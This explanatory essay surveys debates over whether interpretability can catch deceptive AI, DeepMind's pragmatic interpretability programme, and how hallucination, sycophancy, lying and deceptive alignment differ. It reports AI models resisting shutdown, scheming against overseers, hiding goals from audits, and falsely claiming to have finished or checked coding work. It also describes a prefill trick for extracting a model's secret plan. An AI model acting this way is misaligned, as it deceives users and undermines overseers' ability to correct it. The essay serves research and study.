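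Next, the developer has to distinguish a model that represents deception from one that is deceiving someone. A model needs the concept of deception to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a scam, so the "deception" part would be active in both cases even though the model is being honest. To find a part that tracks the model's own lies, researchers need examples in which they already know it lied. The developer therefore has to go back to behavioural tests, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

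Even a correct detector works only if there is something to detect during the inspection. Hubinger compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need to plan for finding itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model that would seize power given the chance doesn't have to think about doing so during an audit. It may have concluded that pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence, and behave well without any further plan. The step therefore fails for deceptive alignment, the failure that people most want to catch. Anthropic did find that simple probes could catch models with a planted trigger, which surprised Charbel-Raphaël. But researchers had trained those models to misbehave, and he wanted to know whether the result would hold for a model that nobody had trained that way.

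The deception may also come from many harmless parts acting together, which would leave no single part to find. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that engineers can check whether a bridge will stand without studying the vibrations of the crystals in its steel, because small-scale events affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If networks are similar, deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a few such behaviours may be active for each word the model produces. Checking every word could then take little work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls this a "plausible myth", meaning a story with a real chance of being true, and does not put its probability above 50%. This shows that interpretability might find deception, but not that the developer in the example has found a way to do it.

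Finally, finding deception helps only if it prevents some harm. Shah objected that if an audit finds a model safe, the model would have been safe without the audit, and if it finds the model dangerous, a less careful company may release a similar one anyway. Training the model again may not help either, because the same procedure may well produce the same fault. For an audit to prevent harm, either the developer needs to know how to correct the fault or a rule has to restrain its competitors.

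If the label has passed tests on new text, activity in the "deception" part is only a reason to look more closely at what the model was doing. We can infer very little from a lack of activity. Anthropic's steering test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided most of these gaps because the auditors judged the model by its behavior.

### Who does the work

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that too many new researchers were going into interpretability. At the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. One organiser's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other technical hackathons. He thought many of these people would reduce risk more by working on regulation, tests for dangerous abilities or public explanation.

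Someone who had run the course replied that the final projects existed to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent time around people who worked on it. Another commenter thought it was almost the only subject where a beginner could do productive work. If they were right, the count is better evidence of how people learn than of how the field will spend its effort, though it still matters if people keep working on whatever they learned first.

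Charbel-Raphaël made little attempt to show that the alternatives were better. He wrote that two YouTube channels, AI Explained and Rob Miles's, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. Ngo complained that he had merely asserted this, and Charbel-Raphaël later agreed that he would need numbers to settle it. He also didn't say who watched the videos or what they did differently afterwards, which is the kind of detail he asked of interpretability.

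### What Charbel-Raphaël took back

About a year and a half after the essay, Charbel-Raphaël estimated how likely each of its claims was to have been correct.

| Claim in 2023 | Later estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | Over 90% | He still knew of no reliable prediction |
| Another method usually does the job better | 30–70% | Basically true so far, but it might change |
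| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong, though auditing was much simpler without interpretability |
| Interpretability may do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% | It had not made models much more capable |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful SAEs probably wouldn't advance capabilities much |

SAEs were the main reason he became more hopeful. Friends of his had tried the idea without success, and it worked better than he had expected. He also softened his view of microscope AI. In 2023 he had written that people learn from game-playing programs by watching them play, not by studying their insides. That same year, researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, whose chess improved.

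These revisions are also relevant to the objection that "I don't see how this would help" is weak evidence about methods nobody has invented. He hadn't seen how SAEs would work or how interpretability would predict future systems. SAEs worked better than he expected, but by his account interpretability still hadn't predicted future systems. His failure to imagine a use was therefore some evidence, but not enough to justify how confidently he first wrote.

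### A path for every project

The critics assume that writing down a path to impact helps separate good projects from bad ones. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped companies build stronger AI, disputes this. Ngo had worked at two of those companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. He argues that people can find a reason why almost any project reduces risk, because the future could go many ways and they need only think of one in which their project helps. Money, prestige and the wish to matter influence which one they think of.

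One of Ngo's examples is the argument from overhangs. If something holds AI back for years while other ingredients, such as chips, keep improving, AI might advance dangerously fast once the obstacle disappears. Some safety researchers concluded that they should make the easy improvements now so that later progress would be slower. They had to assume that something else would still limit progress. Somebody who sped up algorithms could point to the shortage of chips, but other people with similar motives were speeding up investment or chip production. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit was always whatever safety researchers had not yet started to work on.

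Long chains of justification cause a similar problem. Ngo distinguishes between work on the hard parts of alignment, work meant to lead to more of that work, and work meant to support the second kind. He puts Christiano's early theories in the first group and Christiano's work at OpenAI on training from human feedback in the second. Amodei's push for larger language models, which he said would allow better safety research, belongs in the third. People also justified WebGPT on safety grounds, since browsing the web was supposed to make the model more honest. Each step sounded reasonable, but Ngo thinks the people who took these steps drove an enormous share of progress in capabilities and made little progress on alignment.

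This is a more serious objection to the critics than Ngo's earlier argument from electricity, because these projects had a stated path and their supporters could have supplied most of a full claim.

Ngo now puts more trust in research aimed at deep scientific understanding, provided that people of high integrity do it. When someone appeals to hard-to-judge alternatives, such as what a rival would otherwise have done, he wants others to treat it as a rationalisation unless that person has earned their trust. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, answered that Ngo overrates anyone's ability to recognise real progress by argument, and that his policy would leave him open to intellectual fads. Another commenter, Lukas, agreed that people often rationalise but saw no great alternative to reasoning about consequences. A third commenter thought that people who fear rationalisation should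 rely more on standard methods, since others can check them.

### What others can check

Ngo's history is good evidence for writing paths down. He thanks Christiano for recording his reasoning in enough detail to trace, a decade later, what went wrong. Amodei wrote a long document in about 2018 on why larger models would keep improving, but never released it. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had also publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, colleagues could have responded properly when the company began advancing them.

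The overhang argument assumed that chips would be hard to supply much faster, which people could check. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers also came to believe that better software alone might soon cause very rapid progress, which a shortage of chips would not slow. Nobody can check whether the world would have been worse off without the work, and Ngo says this makes the argument unfalsifiable in a sense. But its supporters could have written down in advance what they expected to happen to chip supply and what they would do if they were wrong.

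The same distinction applies to interpretability. Researchers can test this month whether a feature becomes active when a model lies, but they cannot test whether a worse company would have built the model anyway. The critics mostly ask for testable claims, while most of Ngo's examples of rationalisation depend on untestable ones. Some paths need both, as Shah's objection to audits shows, and the untestable part deserves much less weight.

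Similarly, Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove those beliefs or when they change their minds. He and the critics still disagree about timing. The critics want to see a path before many people commit their careers to a project, while Ngo would let researchers follow a deep question and judge them partly by how honestly they report on it.

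Somebody has to be willing to point out that a premise has failed. Ngo thinks people in the field, including himself, were too afraid of criticising powerful people to do this. While writing his history, he reread an old post about the lack of criticism of AI companies and found that he had downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

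## The case for exploring and then checking on a task

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, proposes a compromise in which researchers may choose a question out of curiosity but should test the answer on a task soon afterwards.

The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It changed course partly because progress was disappointing and partly because newer models show more behavior worth studying, such as detecting when someone is testing them. It had also learned how easily researchers fool themselves. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk from the same week, Nanda recalled spending the first half of 2024 improving the accuracy of SAEs without learning much about what anyone could do with them.

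### From an aim to a task

The team's more structured projects begin with an account of how the work could help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. From this account the researchers pick a goal, which they call a North Star, that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. The goal usually concerns future systems, which nobody can study yet, so they also choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change their minds about how close they are to the goal. Nanda explains that the task helps ensure that an insight is true and the goal helps ensure that it is useful.

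Suppose the team wants to catch an AI that is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people in charge of it. The team splits this aim into smaller goals. One is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, and the proxy task is a practice audit like Anthropic's, in which the planted flaw is a hidden goal. Another is to detect deception in future systems, and the proxy task is to catch today's models in lies that nobody trained them to tell, for instance when asked whether they faked the tests on a piece of code.

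The team points out weaknesses in both tasks. In Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise, the auditors received documents that included some obviously suspicious ones from the model's training, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. A real schemer might leave no such documents. For lie detection, researchers first have to find natural examples and show that the model was deceiving someone rather than making a mistake. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone this work until better examples turn up.

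This is most of a path to impact. It includes the failure, the result and, by implication, the auditors who would use that result. It leaves out what a developer should do after catching a schemer, which was Shah's objection to audits.

Another project began with a problem much like that of the robot and the red cup. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. Two researchers working with the team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, took on the task of stopping a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by identifying the part of the model's activity that represented the unwanted concept, as "window" was for the robot, and blocking it during training.

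### The simplest method first

The team calls its rule for choosing tools "method minimalism". Researchers start with whatever is quickest to try, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, adding a steering vector or training a probe. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts. Reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough when the DeepMind team investigated why a model resisted being shut down.

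The rule applies even when a researcher picked the problem because only interpretability seemed able to solve it, since that belief may be wrong. Prompting, for example, often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internal activity, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

By adopting method minimalism, the team concedes much of what Charbel-Raphaël and Casper had asked for, because interpretability now has to compete with other methods for each job. The team says its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It would still welcome an elaborate method, including one based on singular learning theory, if the method verifiably did better on a task that mattered.

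### Two weeks of curiosity

Projects that start from curiosity have no task at first. The researchers choose a promising area and set a time limit, which for the DeepMind team is about two weeks. Every few days they stop to ask what they have found. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show whether their idea is right, and if they can't find one, they move on. The team allows one extension, also with a time limit, and suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project, who is less likely to be attached to it.

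Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a reasoning model learns. Such a model has had extra training in working through problems at length before it answers. They compared one with its base model, the version from before that training. At each word of the reasoning model's text, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

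p(w) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to w as the next word, q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum covers every possible word. If the models agree exactly, D is 0. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 50% chance, the base model gives it 1%, and they agree on the relative chances of the other words, D is about 1.6.

Most of the differences were small. The large ones came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered an earlier step. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it also reconsidered steps reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at doing so at the right time.

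To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody had planned this task at the outset, but it was a real test because the hybrid could easily have done no better than the base model.

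The hybrid doesn't make any AI system safer, and the team doesn't require it to. The researchers were trying to understand something in an important area, so the task only had to show that they understood it correctly. Whether the finding matters for safety therefore depends almost entirely on which area they chose.

### Robustly useful settings

The team calls a good area for exploration a "robustly useful setting". It should look promising from several points of view, rather than only for one path to impact, and it usually resembles an important aspect of future systems. The team's examples include how reasoning models reach their answers, real cases of deception or reward hacking, and whether models have goals or beliefs.

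This brings back a more modest form of broad relevance. The claim is only that an area is worth a couple of weeks of exploration, so a mistake wastes little time. The team excludes toy models, very small language models and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault) from this exploration. It thinks these are so artificial that people may study quirks that real systems don't share. Researchers can still work on them, but they need a convincing goal and task from the start.

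The modest claim can still grow into the larger one. The team admits that the concept of a good setting is fuzzy and subjective, and says it is "somewhat true" that SAEs are one. A finding about reasoning models needs only to be correct, because the setting is supposed to make it relevant. The time limit keeps researchers from spending too long on a bad idea but not on a bad setting, so a group could produce correct findings about reasoning models for years without making any failure less likely.

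One commenter on the post thought the team had excluded the wrong things. Future systems may be aware of their situation and may be scheming, so a model organism with those traits could be a better guide to them than an ordinary current model. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by making a model begin its answer with "My secret plan is". This works on current models partly because they don't guard against it. Researchers could use a model organism that recognized the trick to test whether it would work on a more careful system. Nanda agreed that model organisms are good for testing one specific thing but doubted that people would discover much by exploring them freely. The commenter mostly accepted this, though he still wanted people who develop new methods to use model organisms more.

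### Methods more than findings

The team thinks interpretability mostly contributes to safety through its methods. If a model is very different from future systems, a fact about it is rarely useful in itself, but the method researchers used to find it may work again. For instance, researchers working with the team used an SAE to find parts of a model that respond to people and things it can recall facts about. The team valued this mainly as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for, and less for what it revealed about hallucination.

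Researchers who propose a new method should compare it with simpler ones, usually on a task related to safety. If they propose an explanation instead, they can test it with any nontrivial prediction, but what they explain has to matter for safety.

The team's main priority is for AGI to go well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. It compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

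Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes Nanda's change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". This alone doesn't make the new approach better, because a 2% chance of halving a risk and a 50% chance of reducing it by 2% both reduce it by 1% on average. The case for the change is that the team came to think complete understanding was less likely, and partial understanding more useful, than it had expected.

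### Whether the time limit is too short

Lindsey's team at Anthropic has done some of the work that Nanda's team most admires, but it works differently from Nanda's team. Its members take an interesting question and try things until they understand what is going on. Lindsey thinks tasks are useful as a final check but not much help before then, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began because someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The result was informative partly because nobody had aimed for it. If the researchers had searched for the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that simply made the model behave badly. They could safely try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, but they could learn from the rate of misbehaviour only if they didn't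 try to change it.

In another of Lindsey's projects, researchers studied what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for tasks from the beginning. They think Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover. This may be right, but the project is still evidence against a two-week limit, and weaker evidence against a final check.

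*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), written by the head of an interpretability laboratory, defends work that has no practical task. It compares the pragmatic approach to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who in 1600 were making very useful lenses for spectacles. Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass, pointed a telescope at the sky instead of at ships, and helped to change people's idea of their place in the universe. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is. When a reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle serious questions, Bau agreed and added some of that background.

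Galileo would have done fairly well under the DeepMind team's rules. He first saw Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and worked out within about a week that they were circling the planet, which anyone with a good enough telescope could check. The team doesn't require a discovery in a good setting to have a practical use, and he would have had trouble only if it did. Bau and the team differ more in their goals, since Bau wants to understand thinking for its own sake and the team wants AGI to go well.

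Ngo objected to the ten-year horizon with the same argument he had made about electricity, this time using Newton and Darwin as examples. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if no single piece of it solves the problem. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue only that the field already has plenty of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

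### When success on the task misleads

People who try to improve a measure tend to find ways to do so that don't serve its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could diverge from the goal, and to change the task when it does. But researchers can't always tell when this has happened, because the systems the goal is about don't exist yet.

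*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the worry more exact, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a larger claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new method has a 20% chance of working on future systems, and a method that will work has a 90% chance of passing the task. If 60% of the methods that won't work also pass, a pass raises the chance that the new method works from 20% to only about 27%. If just 10% of them pass, that chance rises to about 69%. Researchers should therefore spend at least as much effort on making the task hard to pass for the wrong reasons as on passing it.

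Controlling a model is also different from understanding it. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, it gave directions to Rome. But if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower to a model edited in this way and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome". The edit had probably added the new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one. The researchers had changed the model's answers, but not by simply replacing one fact with another, as it had first appeared.

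This kind of gap seems common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. That half includes claims with ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which some readers may take less literally, so the share that misleads anyone is probably lower.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the gap will matter more as AI changes. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares making a fix that nobody understands to changing software settings until the program works. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who understands the fix has a better idea of which changes would break it.

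Gao also argues that practical tasks aren't the only source of feedback. Researchers can, for example, remove everything from a network except the parts in their explanation and see whether it still performs the task. His team trained small models with few connections between their parts, and explained some simple behaviours using about half a dozen parts each. These explanations are far simpler than the earlier one of how a model chooses "Mary" over "John", although that study explained an existing model, which is harder. Gao admits that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if Gao would accept a less detailed understanding, his programme might not differ much from the pragmatic one.

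*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests combining the two by training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity. To predict well, the assistant has to learn a lot about the model, and people can then ask the assistant questions. In one version, the assistant's first half turns the activity into a short list of concepts, and its second half answers questions using only that list. Researchers can measure how well the assistant predicts, but they would still have to check that its answers are true.

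### How the approach has fared

A year after the DeepMind team's post, the approach is well established. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, and Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability as one of six main directions in the field. Based on judgement rather than measurement, they expect it to have an impact soon and to work on large models, but rate it only medium for robustness against a model that is trying to deceive. They rate the more ambitious attempt at complete understanding high for robustness, but expect it to take much longer and to be hard to apply to large models. They recommend the pragmatic approach to people who want immediate safety improvements, and the ambitious one to people who want to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour.

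The DeepMind team's examples of this approach succeeding are the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hidden-goal exercise and a study of how models refuse requests, all of which are older than the team's post. They show that researchers can do useful work without complete understanding, which the critics of interpretability had doubted. But nobody seems to have compared groups that use the two-week limit with groups that don't, and the result the team cites first came from Lindsey's group, which doesn't need the limit.

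## Whether hallucination and sycophancy count as deception

Anyone who tests a lie detector on today's models has to decide what counts as deception. Some AI researchers use the word for any regular pattern of misleading users, while others reserve it for a model that is trying to make someone believe something false. Research on flattering chatbots is already research on deception under the first definition, but may have little to do with deception under the second.

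### One false answer, five explanations

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether any court has let a tenant keep bees on a balcony, and the chatbot cites a case that doesn't exist. It may have produced a plausible name because it had no real case to cite, which is hallucination. Or the tenant may have said he was sure there was such a case, and the chatbot went along with him, which is sycophancy. If the chatbot internally represented the case as invented but asserted it anyway, it lied. If it lied to hide that it had skipped the legal search he asked for, that was strategic deception. It would be deceptive alignment if the chatbot had aims its developers never intended, took the conversation for a training exercise, and gave whatever answer it expected to score well so that training wouldn't change those aims.

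| | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Does it serve a goal of the model's? | Is training the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | Yes | Usually not; it may have no view | No | No |
| **Sycophancy** | Often, but deserved praise can be sycophantic too | Sometimes | Unclear; training rewarded approval, but the model may not be seeking it | No |
| **Lying** | Nearly always | Yes | Usually | Not usually |
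| **Strategic deception** | Not necessarily; a selective truth can mislead | It represents the belief it causes as false | Yes | Sometimes |
| **Deceptive alignment** | Not necessarily; good behaviour can mislead without a word | It represents its real goals as different from the ones it shows | Yes, keeping those goals | Yes |

The tenant sees the same words in all five cases. Whether the statement is false is the easiest thing to check but the least useful for working out which case he is in. He would learn more from knowing whether the model represented the claim as false and whether it had a reason to make it, but both are hard to observe. Most of the disagreement over the word "deception" is about whether its definition should depend on things that are so hard to observe.

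### The case for a wide label

Peter Park and colleagues argue that an AI can deceive without having beliefs or goals in the way people do. In their 2023 survey *AI Deception* (a 2025 survey has the same main title), they define deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. It is enough that people are regularly misled and that training favoured something other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a rater. An outsider can often establish both without knowing what goes on inside the model.

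By this standard, Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception. One of their main examples is a 2022 experiment in which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of a user and then a political question from that user. The models tended to give the answer the user would probably agree with, so a conservative and a liberal could get opposite answers to the same question, each believing they had heard an independent view. The 2025 *AI Deception* also calls sycophancy a form of deception and groups it with feints, in which a system playing a game displays false intentions to mislead its opponent.

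Hallucination doesn't count as deception even here. Park and his co-authors exclude it at the start of their survey because a chatbot that makes up facts isn't systematically manipulating anyone.

Owain Evans and colleagues use a wider definition in *Truthful AI* (2021), where AI "lies" are falsehoods that have been actively selected for. Sycophancy meets this definition if training selected for flattering falsehoods because raters preferred them. Hallucinations may count as well. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that developers' usual tests encourage guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model trained to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

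It is odd to call these guesses lies, and Evans and his co-authors keep the word in quotation marks. They propose a more modest standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. The tenant could then complain about the invented case without proving anything about the chatbot's motives. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission can find an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, even if the seller didn't mean to mislead anyone.

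Supporters of a wide label also say that the harm is the same, since a tenant who buys a hive and loses his flat is no better off if the chatbot made an honest mistake. That is a good reason to work on all of these problems, but the five cases need different remedies, so it doesn't justify giving them one name. A search of legal records would probably have prevented the hallucination, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that already represents the case as invented. Training a chatbot to disagree with users more often might cure sycophancy without improving its knowledge of the law.

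The argument that matters most for research is that mild forms of deception may come before serious ones. A model that has learned that pleasing falsehoods earn reward has learned something a scheming model would also need, and researchers can study it now, while it is common and fairly easy to see. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about how behaviour spreads, and experiments have to test it whether or not the behaviour counts as deception.

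### The case for a narrow label

The most exact narrow definition comes from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Call the speaker S, the listener T and the claim φ. S deceives T about φ when

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and his co-authors define belief and intention by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether machines have minds. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been certain anyway.

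Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that his plan for the bees is excellent, and he gives the answer a high rating. To find out whether it praised the plan to get that rating, researchers could guarantee a high rating whatever it wrote. If it then criticised the plan, it had praised the plan for the rating, and if it also didn't believe the praise, it deceived him. If it still praised the plan, it may just have a habit of praising plans. Some sycophancy is therefore deception under this definition and some isn't, and researchers have to find out which. The hallucinated court case can meet the second and third conditions, because the tenant believes it and the chatbot may have no belief about it. It fails the first unless the chatbot was trying to get him to do something.

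Apollo Research, a company that tests models for this kind of behaviour, defined strategic deception in 2023 as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Park's definition is very similar but lacks the word "attempting", so it requires showing only that the model regularly misled people, not that it was trying to.

People who worry about AI takeover have drawn this distinction before. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which collects descriptions of sycophancy to build a questionnaire, begins with one from a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, in which sycophants do whatever makes you happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of your instructions. Cotra imagined a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire someone to run it, and she divided the applicants into saints, sycophants and schemers. Schemers secretly want the job for their own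 purposes. She thought sycophants were dangerous too, but she put them in a separate category because they have no hidden purpose.

Other writers would narrow the label for reasons that seem weaker. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into how people communicate, treats flattery as close to deception but distinct from it, and notes that sycophantic statements may be accurate. Both points are useful. It also holds that AI systems lack intentionality and conscious goals. If that ruled out deception, it would do so in every case, including that of a model that carefully concealed sabotage from its developers. Ward's definition avoids this problem because it requires only behaviour that responds to outcomes.

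*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, but then applies the term more broadly. The same passage describes "sycophantic deception" as telling users what they want to hear instead of "true beliefs or accurate information". A model can fail to give accurate information without any such mismatch, because it may not have the information.

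### What a name can smuggle in

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He proposed calling the part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

Lipton and the statistician Jacob Steinhardt made a similar complaint about machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They objected to technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest more than the work has shown. One of their examples, "fear", came from one of Lipton's own papers.

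The word "sycophancy" can itself suggest a motive. Park and colleagues introduce it by describing people who use deceptive tactics to win favour with the powerful, then apply it to chatbots that agree with their users. A reader can easily assume that the chatbots also want favour, but Park and colleagues say the cause of their behaviour is unclear. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, larger models were more sycophantic, while more training by reward didn't increase sycophancy. Park and colleagues take this as a hint that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation. People often talk to others who share their views, so a model that predicts text well might agree with a user without aiming at approval. Training on approval can still reward agreement, so both causes may be at work.

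"Hallucination" has the opposite fault, since it suggests that the model misperceived something. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense, is a more accurate term. A bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether the statement is true. This seems a fair description of many hallucinations, and it also explains why they fit badly into an argument about deception.

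Christopher Summerfield and colleagues applied the same caution to more serious claims in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers fond of their animals collected striking anecdotes, and a chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed. Summerfield and his colleagues thought that scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions, and too readily described models as wanting or pretending.

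Their main target was research that already claims to study strategic deception. A narrow label requires more evidence from anyone who uses the word "deception", so it doesn't favour that research over work on sycophancy.

### When agreement may be sincere

A chatbot that changes its answer after a user objects may have changed its estimate of the right answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises this possibility in its title. In-context updating means revising a view based on the conversation, which people usually want a model to do.

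Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%, and the user says the answer is B. If users are three times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right, the odds go from 60:40 in favour of A to 60:120. The model should now give B a 67% chance, so switching to B is honest. If it had started out 99% sure of A, the same objection would leave it about 97% sure. If it still switched to B after updating this way, it would be saying something it represents as false.

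A study that counts only how often models give in will mix these two cases, in proportions that depend heavily on how hard its questions are. Calling the whole count a rate of deception, or of honest updating, would therefore be misleading. Researchers could separate the cases by asking again when the model has nobody to please, for example by telling it that the user has left and a stranger needs the right answer. If the model stays with B, the user probably persuaded it. If it goes back to A, it was probably humouring him.

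### WebGPT as an honesty project

WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search the web, quote what it found and write answers with references. The project's supporters expected browsing to make the model more honest. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls hearing this argument from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and says it was apparently enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

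A search engine can make a model more accurate without making it more honest about what it knows. The tenant's chatbot would have been less likely to invent a case if it could have searched for one. But a search engine would also help a deceptive chatbot find a real case that looked relevant and wasn't. OpenAI's December 2021 announcement used a better label, "factual accuracy". On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best version's answers were true about 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time.

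The honesty label has a reasonable defence. References let people check an answer, so raters can stop rewarding confident inventions, and training then rewards the model less for inventing things. This is a real path to impact, and Evans and his co-authors would recognise it as work on truthfulness. But the WebGPT paper also warned that a capable enough model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources didn't fairly represent the evidence, and it reported early signs of this. So the project might have reduced hallucination while rewarding a subtler way of misleading people.

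WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback but dropped the unreliable browser, which was the part that was supposed to make the model honest. Ngo is one person remembering an argument from five years earlier, so the details may be off. If he has it roughly right, using a broader word than "accuracy" helped recruit safety researchers to a project whose main effect was on capabilities.

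### What OpenAI measures as deception

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports how the company tested the model, has separate headings for hallucination, sycophancy and deception. It counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions to the user. In one deception test, researchers asked questions about pictures they had removed. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered confidently about 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A model that describes a picture it never received could also be hallucinating, so the categories can overlap despite their separate headings.

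OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination separately from deception, using conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its deception section mainly covers whether the model reports its own work accurately. One test counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claims that the model has finished or checked something, or is still working on it in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and it fails if its final message doesn't mention this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against dishonesty, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

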